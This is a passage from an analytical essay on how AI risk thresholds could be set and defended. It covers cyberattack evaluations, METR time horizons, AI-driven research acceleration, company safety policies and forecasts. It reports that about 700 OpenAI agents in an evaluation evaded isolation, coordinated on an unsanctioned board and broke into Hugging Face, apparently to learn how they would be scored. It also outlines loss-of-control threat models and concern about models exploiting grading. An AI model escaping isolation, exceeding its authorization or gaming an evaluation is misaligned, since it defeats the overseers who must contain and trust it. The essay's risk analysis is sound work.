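The gap is therefore smaller than it first seems. Even 6 against 2 is weak evidence from so few runs, since two equally capable models would differ by at least that much 17% of the time, according to a standard exact test. Digital Watch reports that GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on a set of shorter expert-level tasks, at 71.4% to 68.6%.

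An AI model's apparent capability, unlike a chemical's potency, also depends on how much computing the tester pays for. The institute let each model process up to 100 million tokens per run and expects that a higher limit would have produced better results.

The simulation is easier than a real attack because the attacker starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

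#### A line at the first success

Anterola and colleagues propose requiring developers to add safeguards once a model completes the whole simulation with a fixed computing budget. They argue that this threshold would be justified even if their dollar figures were wrong, because going from never completing the attack to sometimes completing it is a real change in what AI can do. The threshold is easier to defend than the $67.9 billion estimate, since anyone with the simulation can repeat the test.

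But the test can miss a capable model, because a model that fails all ten runs could still have a true success rate as high as 31%. EPA gives the same upper limit for the rate of illness when none of ten animals falls ill.

A model can also cross the line by chance. Anterola and colleagues want the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, so that a single noisy result does not decide the outcome. But with the type of interval they chose, the lower end is above zero as soon as one run succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 5% would cross the line in about 40% of ten-run tests and 92% of fifty-run tests. They are right that testers need to fix the number of runs in advance, but someone still has to choose that number, and it determines how strict the rule is.

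#### What the companies had promised

In April 2026, OpenAI had a formal threshold for cyber capabilities and Anthropic did not. The table shows how the policies that Anterola and colleagues compared in July treat these capabilities.

| Developer | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | The model removes bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, either by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and use of important software flaws |
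| OpenAI, "Critical" | Without human help, the model can exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
| Google DeepMind | The model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic | None |

In an earlier policy, Anthropic described worrying cyber abilities but said the exact threshold was not yet clear. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped this category. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8.

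OpenAI's definition describes what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm would follow. A model could therefore meet the first but not the second. Neither company gives a number, so applying "reasonably hardened" and "severe scale" takes as much judgement as applying "significant" in the thresholds for biological weapons.

OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and released it to the public with strict safeguards, reserving a less restricted version for vetted defenders. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview more tightly, although no threshold required it to. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), only about 40 organisations had access by early May. The $67.9 billion figure therefore applies to a public release that Anthropic had decided against.

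A company can evidently be cautious without a threshold, and a company with one may still choose a wider release. OpenAI's threshold added a commitment that outsiders could read beforehand and compare with what the company did. Anthropic's customers and regulators had to trust that it would decide similarly next time, perhaps when a competitor was about to release an equally capable model.

Withholding a model prevents less harm once another model with similar abilities is available, so the effect of a release depends on what else is on the market as well as on the model itself. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it expected other companies to need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities, Axios reports, but GPT-5.5 came out 16 days later.

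### Can real attacks supply the missing numbers?

Researchers could replace some of the experts' guesses if they knew which attacks had used AI and what damage AI had added. Two prominent cases show how much they would have to find out.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used its Claude model in an espionage campaign against about 30 targets around the world. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and said that AI had done most of the work and that a few of the attempts had succeeded. CivAI's *AI is Changing the Economics of Cybercrime* cites the campaign as a sign of how fast AI is changing cybercrime.

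This gives a number of attempts and a rough success rate, which is more than anyone has for biological attacks, but it doesn't show how much uplift AI provided. State-sponsored groups were breaking into organisations long before they had AI, and nobody knows how many of the same targets this group would have reached without it. The damage is also hard to price. Lukosiute and colleagues left stolen secrets, among other losses, out of their $500 billion total, so even a very successful espionage campaign might barely change it.

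Anthropic could describe the campaign because it could see how people were using its model. If the attackers had run a downloaded model on their own computers, no developer would have had those records. Reported cases therefore overrepresent attacks that used models developers can monitor.

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026 caused a clear financial loss of about $6.3 billion. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). According to Binance's own investigation, the attackers spent months preparing, using sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

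The AI tool belonged to Binance. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that this was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. The part of the $6.3 billion loss that depended on AI could be anywhere from none, if the thieves would have found another way in, to all of it, if the tool was their only way in. A researcher plotting the theft on a curve would have to choose a point in that range.

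It's also unclear what the dose would be. The calculations by Murray and Anterola start from how much an AI model helps an attacker. Here the weakness was in a system that the victim had installed, and giving the attacker a more capable model might have made no difference. Using the number of malicious users as the dose would also miss an attack like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's own agents carried out during a test.

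One theft of this size equals more than a third of all losses reported to the FBI in 2024. A single case can therefore make yearly totals jump or fall, which makes a gradual increase due to AI even harder to see. Murray and colleagues point out that if a calculation predicted a tenfold rise in damage and none appeared, researchers would know to look for a mistake. The 14% rise that Anterola and colleagues predict would be much harder to check.

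### Ten points off a hacking score

The Chinese developer Moonshot deliberately made Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, less capable by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot's previous model had scored 33%.

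How much harm this prevents depends on how the score relates to harm, which the test result doesn't establish. If harm is proportional to the score, the harm falls by about 10%. If the score is the chance of completing each step of a five-step attack, the chance of completing the whole attack falls from 61% to 35%, so the harm falls by more than 40%. If the only additional tasks the model now fails are ones that criminals don't need or can do themselves, the harm stays the same.

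Moonshot has since let anyone download the model. Under the exposure factors that Anterola and colleagues assume, this would double the harm compared with public access through the developer, more than cancelling either reduction. People who download it can also train it further, and may be able to restore some of what Moonshot left out.

Whether Kimi K3.1 Pro is better or worse at hacking depends on the comparison. It is worse than it would have been with the removed material, but its score is still almost two and a half times that of the model it replaced.

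## Autonomy and automated AI research: a measure of capability without a measured harm

Cybercrime does enough damage every year for researchers to try to estimate how much AI adds. They have no such total for the harm that might result if developers lost control of AI systems or if AI sped up its own development. But they do have a measure, in hours, of the abilities behind both dangers.

### The time horizon

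METR, the AI evaluation group, rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs to do them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it should succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

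To estimate time horizons, METR times people on a large set of mostly software tasks and runs each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR then fits an S-shaped logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the time people took.

| Time a skilled person needs | Successful runs, out of 8 | Success rate on the fitted curve |
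|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 7 | 87% |
| 1 hour | 5 | 65% |
| 4 hours | 3 | 35% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 13% |

With *t* in hours, the best-fitting curve is:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/2)^{0.9}}$$

This equals 50% when *t* is 2, so the model's 50% horizon is two hours. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of about 26 minutes, which matters more to someone who needs reliable work.

Toxicologists fit curves of this shape to find the dose that harms half the animals. METR's curve is also measured at many points, but it relates the length of a task to failure to complete it. The horizon reduces that curve to one number for each model. That number could serve as the dose on a second curve, with harm as the response, but nobody has measured that curve.

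The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were growing roughly tenfold a year, doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

#### How good a unit is it?

An extra hour of human time does not always make a task harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that every measure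 of AI capability has this problem, because none has equal steps like the degrees on a thermometer.

The human times are uncertain too. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for errors in them might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though the right correction could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, found that counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. A larger systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so METR's data are better for measuring how fast models improve than for deciding whether a model's horizon has passed, say, 40 hours.

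The choice of tasks makes an even bigger difference. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed slightly less than half of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks, which suggests a horizon of two or three hours on that work. METR's test tasks gave a horizon about ten times as long. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data imply. The comparison depends on those extrapolations, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, but it is still a good reason not to read 27 hours as the length of job a company can safely hand over.

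METR also warns that capability is getting harder to measure. To estimate a horizon, it needs tasks that the best models often fail, and people have to complete those tasks first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

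Many important research skills also produce work that a computer can't check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A longer horizon on coding tasks may therefore not mean equal progress in choosing which research to do.

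### From long tasks to disaster

Long horizons matter for two main threat models. In the first, loss of control, a model acts against its developer's wishes, gets past the people and programs supervising it, and does serious harm before anyone can stop it. In the second, AI systems do so much AI research that new models arrive faster than people can test them or build defences. Faster progress could also make a loss of control more likely and lead to dangerous biological and cyber abilities sooner.

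| Threat model | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A model can complete long tasks without help | Time horizons, mostly on software tasks |
| | It acts against its developer's wishes | Incidents and tests, but no reliable rate |
| | It gets past monitoring and other safeguards | Individual failures |
| | People cannot stop it before it does catastrophic harm | No observed cases |
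| Acceleration | AI does more of the research | Developers' internal figures |
| | AI research as a whole speeds up | Estimates with several possible explanations |
| | Each improvement makes the next come sooner | A short record |
| | People cannot adapt in time, and catastrophic harm follows | No observed cases |

METR is still working on the first step in assessing the risk of loss of control, which is measuring the capabilities that could lead to it. Its *Progress Report* (2025) sets the goals of finding better predictors of those capabilities and learning how benchmark scores relate to real-world abilities.

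The acceleration model depends heavily on whether AI progress speeds up further progress. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, explains that better AI systems do more research, but that further improvements become harder to find.

Suppose it takes 12 months of work to build an AI system that doubles the speed of research. If each further doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the next takes 9 months at the new speed, and the one after that takes less than 7. If each needs three times as much, the next takes 18 months and the one after that takes 27. Progress speeds up if the work needed grows by less than a factor of two with each doubling, and slows down if it grows by more.

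Nobody knows the real factor, but there is some evidence about parts of the loop. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers recent models much more useful as research labour than previously thought, and sees evidence that more labour speeds up research even when computing power does not grow any faster. But a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow research later, and Davidson thinks whether the acceleration will continue "could go either way".

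Even a good measurement of the feedback loop would give only the speed of progress. Someone would still have to estimate how often faster progress leads to a disaster and how bad the disaster would be.

### How much of the research AI does

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models.

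In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success in October was lowest for writing the code that serves models to users (25%) and highest for monitoring training runs (79%).

Anthropic's percentage is a share of work and OpenAI's is a success rate, so they can't show which company has automated more research. OpenAI's figure also depends on what its staff choose to delegate. If researchers begin to trust the agents with harder tasks of the same length, the success rate could fall while the agents become more useful.

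To estimate AI's effect on progress as a whole, METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that other ways of analysing Anthropic's scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

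Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than the acceleration itself. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Nobody attributed that change to AI systems doing research. Anthropic's progress changed similarly in late 2025, so the company may have benefited from the same training method a year later. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the change in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration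 on three of four measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results.

None of these figures measures harm. If AI led 26% of a company's research, the work might include better monitoring as well as more dangerous models, and a company with a lower figure might supervise its agents badly. The percentages are like data on how fast a factory is expanding production of a solvent that nobody has tested on animals. Such data would be a reason to test the solvent soon, but wouldn't be enough to estimate how many people it will make ill.

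### The companies' thresholds for AI research

Developers state their thresholds for automated AI research in terms of speed. The table takes the OpenAI and Google DeepMind wording from *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. For Anthropic's July 2026 version, it uses Cotra's (2026) description in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

| Developer | Required pace | Baseline | Role of AI |
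|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice as fast, whether observed or expected | The fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research | Automation is a plausible cause |
| OpenAI | A new generation of model in a fifth of the usual time, for several months | Equivalent progress in 2024 | The model causes the improvement |
| Google DeepMind | "Substantially" faster | Historical rates | Developers have used the model to speed up the work |

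These thresholds are more measurable than "significant help" with a biological weapon, at least where they contain numbers. Anthropic defines twice the rate as making two years of baseline progress in one, which is different from doubling each researcher's productivity. If a normal year made AI development nine times more effective, a year at twice the rate would make it 81 times more effective.

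A threshold of exactly two doesn't help much when the estimate is 1.9 and its interval includes 2. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic said it was plausible that the overall factor was above 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic later stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

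METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had crossed the threshold, yet agrees that their catastrophic risk was low. These two judgments are consistent because METR treats the threshold as an early warning. Crossing it therefore doesn't indicate any particular amount of risk. Anthropic can use the factor of two to decide when to look more closely, but it has to judge the danger by other means.

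### A line at five times the usual pace

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold for automated AI research in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. A model would cross it by speeding up AI progress to at least five times the trend rate for at least three months. For biological weapons and cyberattacks, they start from expected harm. They consider expected harm infeasible to calculate for automated AI research, which has no precedent, so they look for a threshold that the companies' existing wording already implies.

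They justify the combination of five times and three months by comparing two policies. Under Anthropic's policy, a year at twice the normal pace produces one extra year of progress. If OpenAI's "several months" means three, its policy produces the same extra amount:

$$(2 - 1) \times 12\ \text{months} = (5 - 1) \times 3\ \text{months} = 12\ \text{months}$$

But the proposed rule tests only the pace, not the extra progress. A company could run at twice the normal pace for ten years, gaining ten extra years of progress, without crossing its threshold. The proposal is therefore much weaker than Anthropic's requirement, as its designers intend, because they want a minimum that every company could accept.

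To apply the rule, the paper uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks so that it can keep rising after individual tests become too easy. On the version Anthropic publishes, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145, and Claude Mythos Preview, released 134 days later, scored 161. For the baseline, the paper uses two older Claude models, released 357 days apart, which scored 122 and 138.

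$$\frac{(161 - 145)/134}{(138 - 122)/357} \approx 2.66$$

Mythos Preview did not cross the line. It gained 16 points and would have needed to gain about 30 in the same time. Anterola and colleagues took the scores from the PDF version of Anthropic's safety report and warn that they are slightly imprecise. An error of one point in each score could move the ratio anywhere from 2.1 to 3.4, which is still below 5, but an error of that size could change the result for a model closer to the line.

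#### Can such a limit be defended?

An advantage of the rule is that anyone with the scores and dates can do the calculation, without guessing how many attackers exist or how much harm a takeover would cause. Anterola and colleagues also argue that faster progress deserves attention whatever causes it, since it would make every other risk from AI arrive sooner. The baseline has to come from a fixed period, because otherwise a steady acceleration would keep raising the trend and might never trigger the rule.

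They say the index only has to measure how fast capability changes, not its level. But measuring a rate depends heavily on each point of the index representing the same gain in ability. If one point near 160 represents a larger gain than one point near 130, a constant number of points per year would conceal an acceleration. The index may still be useful, since other research has found that its slope changes fairly little with the choice of benchmarks. The slope is therefore repeatable, but it may not measure how much more dangerous each new model is.

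The result also depends on release dates, so a company could stay below the line by releasing a model later. An auditor would need to know when the company first had the model. And the rule measures acceleration only after it has happened. By the time a model shows a fivefold acceleration, the research that produced it is finished, and the model can be used to speed up the next round.

A limit on pace doesn't limit how capable models become either. A company that never exceeds the old trend will eventually build the same models as a faster one, but people will have more time to prepare for them. The rule is therefore justified only if people need that time.

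Researchers could measure some of the time people need to respond. Active Site, for example, published its biology trial six months after the laboratory work ended. In that time, developers would make 30 months' worth of progress at five times the old pace, or about 11 months' worth at 1.9 times. If developers need several months to test a model and build safeguards for it, an expert body could calculate how fast progress can go before testing falls a full generation behind. It could defend that limit without estimating the probability of a disaster, much as the IAEA plans inspections without estimating how likely a government is to cheat. The fivefold figure comes from OpenAI's policy, and the paper does not connect it with how long people need to respond.

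#### A different measure, a different answer

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pretraining loss as another basis for shared limits. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, after its first stage of training. As Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, developers would commit not to go beyond each limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. This would connect a measure of capability to the state of the safeguards, but not to an amount of harm.

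Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. If the fivefold rule used this measure and ignored the cause, OpenAI would already have crossed its threshold. But the acceleration may have an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of human research at once.

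The loss also doesn't reflect what a model learns later in training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for successful answers. If regulators limited only the loss, developers would have a reason to put more effort into that stage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that differences in training data and in how models divide up text make the measure hard to compare across companies, but still considers it useful.

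### What one break-in can show

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation would score them.

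The early stages of loss of control are no longer entirely hypothetical. AI agents did something their developer had not authorized, and the developer's safeguards failed to stop them. OpenAI called the event a "warning shot". In November, California sued the company, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

In *「超知能」近づく？*, an opinion article in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, Gebru and Bender blame the incident on poor security and object that talk of a runaway model shifts responsibility from the company to its product. Their explanation is compatible with concern about capability, because less capable agents might not have been able to use the opening that weak isolation gave them. The incident alone can't show how much each factor contributed.

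It also cannot give a useful rate. If such break-ins happened at random at a constant rate, one in a year would be compatible with anything from one in 40 years to more than five a year (a 95% confidence interval). The rate is unlikely to be constant, since developers keep changing their models, how many agents they run and how they isolate them. The 700 agents are not 700 independent observations either, because they took part in the same evaluation and communicated with each other. Engineers would call this a common-cause failure, like the identical defective relays at the Kahl reactor.

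Researchers could measure part of a dose-response curve by putting models of different capability through the same closed test, with the same safeguards, and counting how often each one breaks the rules in a known number of attempts. The dose would be the model's capability, and the response would be its rate of rule-breaking. Researchers would still have to judge how often such behaviour leads to serious harm outside the test.

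### What experts expect

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's account of the Hinton Lectures. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the grading.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *AI researchers debate what we should do next* the same month. In it, Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower progress, gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

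The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. A panel that the Forecasting Research Institute questioned in April and May 2026 gave much later dates for a different milestone, AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens within the century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The panel answered before the summer's advances in mathematics and before METR published evidence that research at Anthropic had accelerated.

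Christiano's forecast is about a harm but has no probability, while the others are about what AI will be able to do, so they aren't estimates of the same risk. To get from a date to a risk, someone has to estimate how likely a catastrophe is once AI reaches the milestone.

Suppose an intelligence explosion has a 1% chance of leading to a catastrophe. Erdil's 20% chance of an explosion before 2029 then implies a 0.2% chance, or one in 500, of a catastrophe from such an explosion. That is a high risk by the standards of nuclear safety, even though it starts from a relatively sceptical forecast. If the chance of an explosion leading to a catastrophe is 10% instead of 1%, the risk is one in 50, and if it is 0.1%, the risk is one in 5,000. That hundredfold range is far wider than the gap between Erdil's 20% and the AI Futures Project's 65%, and no measurement of time horizons or research speed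 can narrow it.

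## Can a line be defended without a measured curve?

A sceptic about AI thresholds could argue like this:

1. A defensible limit needs a known relation between what it limits and the harm.
2. AI threat models supply no such relation.
3. So expert bodies cannot yet set defensible limits on AI.

The developer Cohere has reasoned similarly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that Cohere's safety policy leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons and autonomous AI, on the grounds that the methods for studying whether such abilities will arise and cause harm are immature.

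The conclusion follows from the two premises, but "defensible" and "known" are both ambiguous. A limit is defensible if the people who set it can give reasons an informed opponent can check, and can say what evidence would make them move it. It need not be the only reasonable limit, since European agencies defend limits for bisphenol A that are a thousandfold apart.

A relation between dose and harm could be "known" in the strict sense that someone has measured it at the level where the limit lies. It could also be known in the looser sense that there is good reason to think more of something brings more harm, even if nobody can say how much more. AI has no known relation in the strict sense, but requiring one would rule out many limits that people accept. Requiring one in the looser sense is plausible, but at least some AI risks meet that requirement.

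### Limits beyond the reach of the data

The public radiation limit fails the strict test because it is a hundredth of the dose below which the survivors' data become unclear. The NRC said in 1991 that it extended the line to such low doses as a matter of policy. The sceptic can fairly answer that the NRC had a line to extend. The example therefore shows that regulators can set a limit below the doses where the curve was measured, but it doesn't show that they can set one without any measured curve.

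A good curve doesn't settle where to put the limit either. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey of the probabilities that authorities accept for accidents killing 1,000 people. British rules on transporting dangerous substances allow a chance of one in a million a year, while Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels allow one in 100 billion. The activities differ, but both limits are already probabilities of the same outcome, so further measurement of harm could not close the gap.

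Most regulators seem to have copied such figures from other industries or countries. Few have worked out systematically whether the benefits justify the risk. Maritime regulators tried to do this by taking the ratio of benefit to deaths in aviation and applying it to ships, using company revenue as a proxy for benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries.

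### A trigger instead of a forecast

A capability threshold can simply mark the point at which a developer must act, without being a claim about how much harm will follow. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which developers have to prepare safeguards against severe harm before they have clear evidence of the abilities that could cause it. Google DeepMind therefore tries to forecast when a model will reach each threshold, so that the safeguards are ready in time.

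*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) says that a capability threshold should be reasonably convenient to measure, and that someone should be able to justify why reaching it makes the threat more likely. This is a known relation in the looser sense, since it requires knowing the direction of the effect but not its size.

Size does matter once a safeguard costs something, though a rough figure may be enough. Suppose the harm is an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. At about $10 million per death, the value implied by the NRC's figures for radiation, that is a loss of $1 trillion. Suppose also that a safeguard removes half of the risk that AI adds. The safeguard pays for itself if the added risk is at least:

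$$\frac{\text{yearly cost of the safeguard}}{\$1\ \text{trillion} \times 0.5}$$

With invented costs for two measures, this gives:

| Measure | Yearly cost | Added risk at which it pays for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on dangerous biology requests | $100 million | 0.02% a year |
| Ban on downloadable versions of the strongest models | $20 billion | 4% a year |

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, the median superforecaster's estimate of the yearly risk of such an epidemic rose by about 0.3 percentage points if AI matched a top team of virologists, and the median expert's rose by 1.2 points. Although the experts' increase is four times as large, on these assumptions both groups should favor the filters but not the ban. An expert body could therefore defend the filters without deciding which group is right.

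It would still rely on their forecasts. If the superforecasters' figure were more than about 15 times too high, the filters would not be worth their cost.

### Can anyone use the probabilities?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think errors of that size are quite possible. Their 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, is about human extinction, but much of its reasoning applies to other rare disasters. A forecaster can justify a probability with a record of similar events, as car insurers do, or with a reliable theory of how the event comes about. They argue that forecasters have neither for extinction caused by AI and can rely only on their own judgement.

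Those judgements vary widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. Few participants changed their minds, although they had months to persuade each other.

A good track record doesn't help much either, because a forecaster who exaggerates rare disasters can look just as skilled as one who doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1% and so hugely overstates the rarest dangers. Under a common scoring rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better.

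They also argue on political grounds that a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and that citing forecasters' judgment is not enough. This matters most when a policy places heavy burdens on particular people, as in their example of restricting the release of open models. In the table above, the ban is the measure that most needs such an explanation and the one that the forecasts fail to support.

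The essay gives a good reason not to base a burdensome rule on a single probability. Its objection is weaker against an undemanding trigger, which can tolerate large errors, and it doesn't show that governments can avoid judging the risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company accepts some level of risk whenever it releases a model, whether or not it states one. Leaving autonomous AI out of a policy, as Cohere did, is also a decision about how much risk to accept.

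### What the threat models do supply

The evidence for the second premise varies with the threat. For biological weapons, the Active Site trial tested only one generation of models, and its results were too imprecise to settle how much AI helps. For cyberattack, researchers can start from real crimes and losses, although the modelers themselves chose most of the inputs behind the $67.9 billion estimate. Studies of automated AI research have measured speed but not harm.

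Some of this evidence supports the view that harm rises with capability, though none of it measures the curve. If a model can carry out a whole simulated attack on a company network, there is good reason to expect it to help some attackers with poorly defended targets. That is enough to justify asking for safeguards, but not to say how many attacks they will prevent.

Koessler and colleagues propose a way to use risk estimates without fully trusting them. A company or regulator would first set a risk threshold, such as the largest increase it will accept in the yearly chance of a given disaster. It would then use threat models to estimate which capabilities would push the risk past that threshold, and set capability thresholds there. For decisions about a particular model, it would rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because tests of capability are much less uncertain than estimates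 of risk. Under this proposal, the risk estimates should inform decisions at every stage but not determine them.

Deriving a capability threshold from a chosen level of acceptable risk doesn't make the risk estimates any better. If the threat model is wrong by a factor of ten, the threshold will be in the wrong place, and the error may be harder to notice once the threshold is a description of what a model can do instead of a number. The advantage is that people choose the acceptable risk before they know which model it will affect. Otherwise, a company can look at the estimate for a finished product and decide that the risk is acceptable after all.

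The method would also help compare thresholds for different dangers. At present a company could set its biological threshold where the risk is one in 100 and its cyber threshold where it is one in 100,000 without noticing the difference. Koessler and colleagues found that companies had mostly asked whether a capability could lead to a catastrophe, and paid less attention to how likely that was.

They admit that a risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy is to have different assessors estimate separate steps of an attack, so that none of them controls the total. Another is for regulators to make their own estimates. These would add information, because governments have intelligence about attackers and weak points in society, while companies know what their models can do and how people use them.

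### The sceptic's replies

A sceptic can accept all this and still point out that radiation scientists extrapolate down from measured harm, whereas AI researchers have to extrapolate up.

Extrapolating upward can sometimes work. Narayanan and Kapoor accept it for asteroids, where astronomers use data on thousands of small impacts to estimate the frequency of large ones that nobody has observed. This works because the same physics governs both. There is no such assurance for AI, because uplift could jump when a model removes the last obstacle. An expert body that extends a line upward therefore has to explain why it expects no such jump, or leave a margin in case there is one.

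The sceptic can add that models, attackers and defenders all change, whereas livers stay the same. Even a perfect curve for the models of mid-2025 would describe products that few people still use. The usual answer is to revise the thresholds. Google DeepMind expected its 2024 framework, which Raman and colleagues quote, to change substantially as the company learned more about the risks and benefits. The company also wants to use AI to strengthen society's defences, for example by quickly repairing flaws in critical infrastructure, so that even someone with access to dangerous abilities could not do severe harm. If that works, the same model will become less dangerous over time, and a threshold could reasonably rise.

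But a company under commercial pressure also has reasons to raise a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some commitments had weakened between versions without a clear justification. Unless companies publish and explain each change, outsiders can't easily tell whether they are adapting to new evidence or weakening their commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic also both had clauses for judging their safeguards partly against what competitors did. Koessler and colleagues warn that such comparisons could lead every company to behave recklessly because it expects the others to. A revision is easier to defend if the company said beforehand what would justify it, such as evidence that hospitals now repair known flaws within a week.

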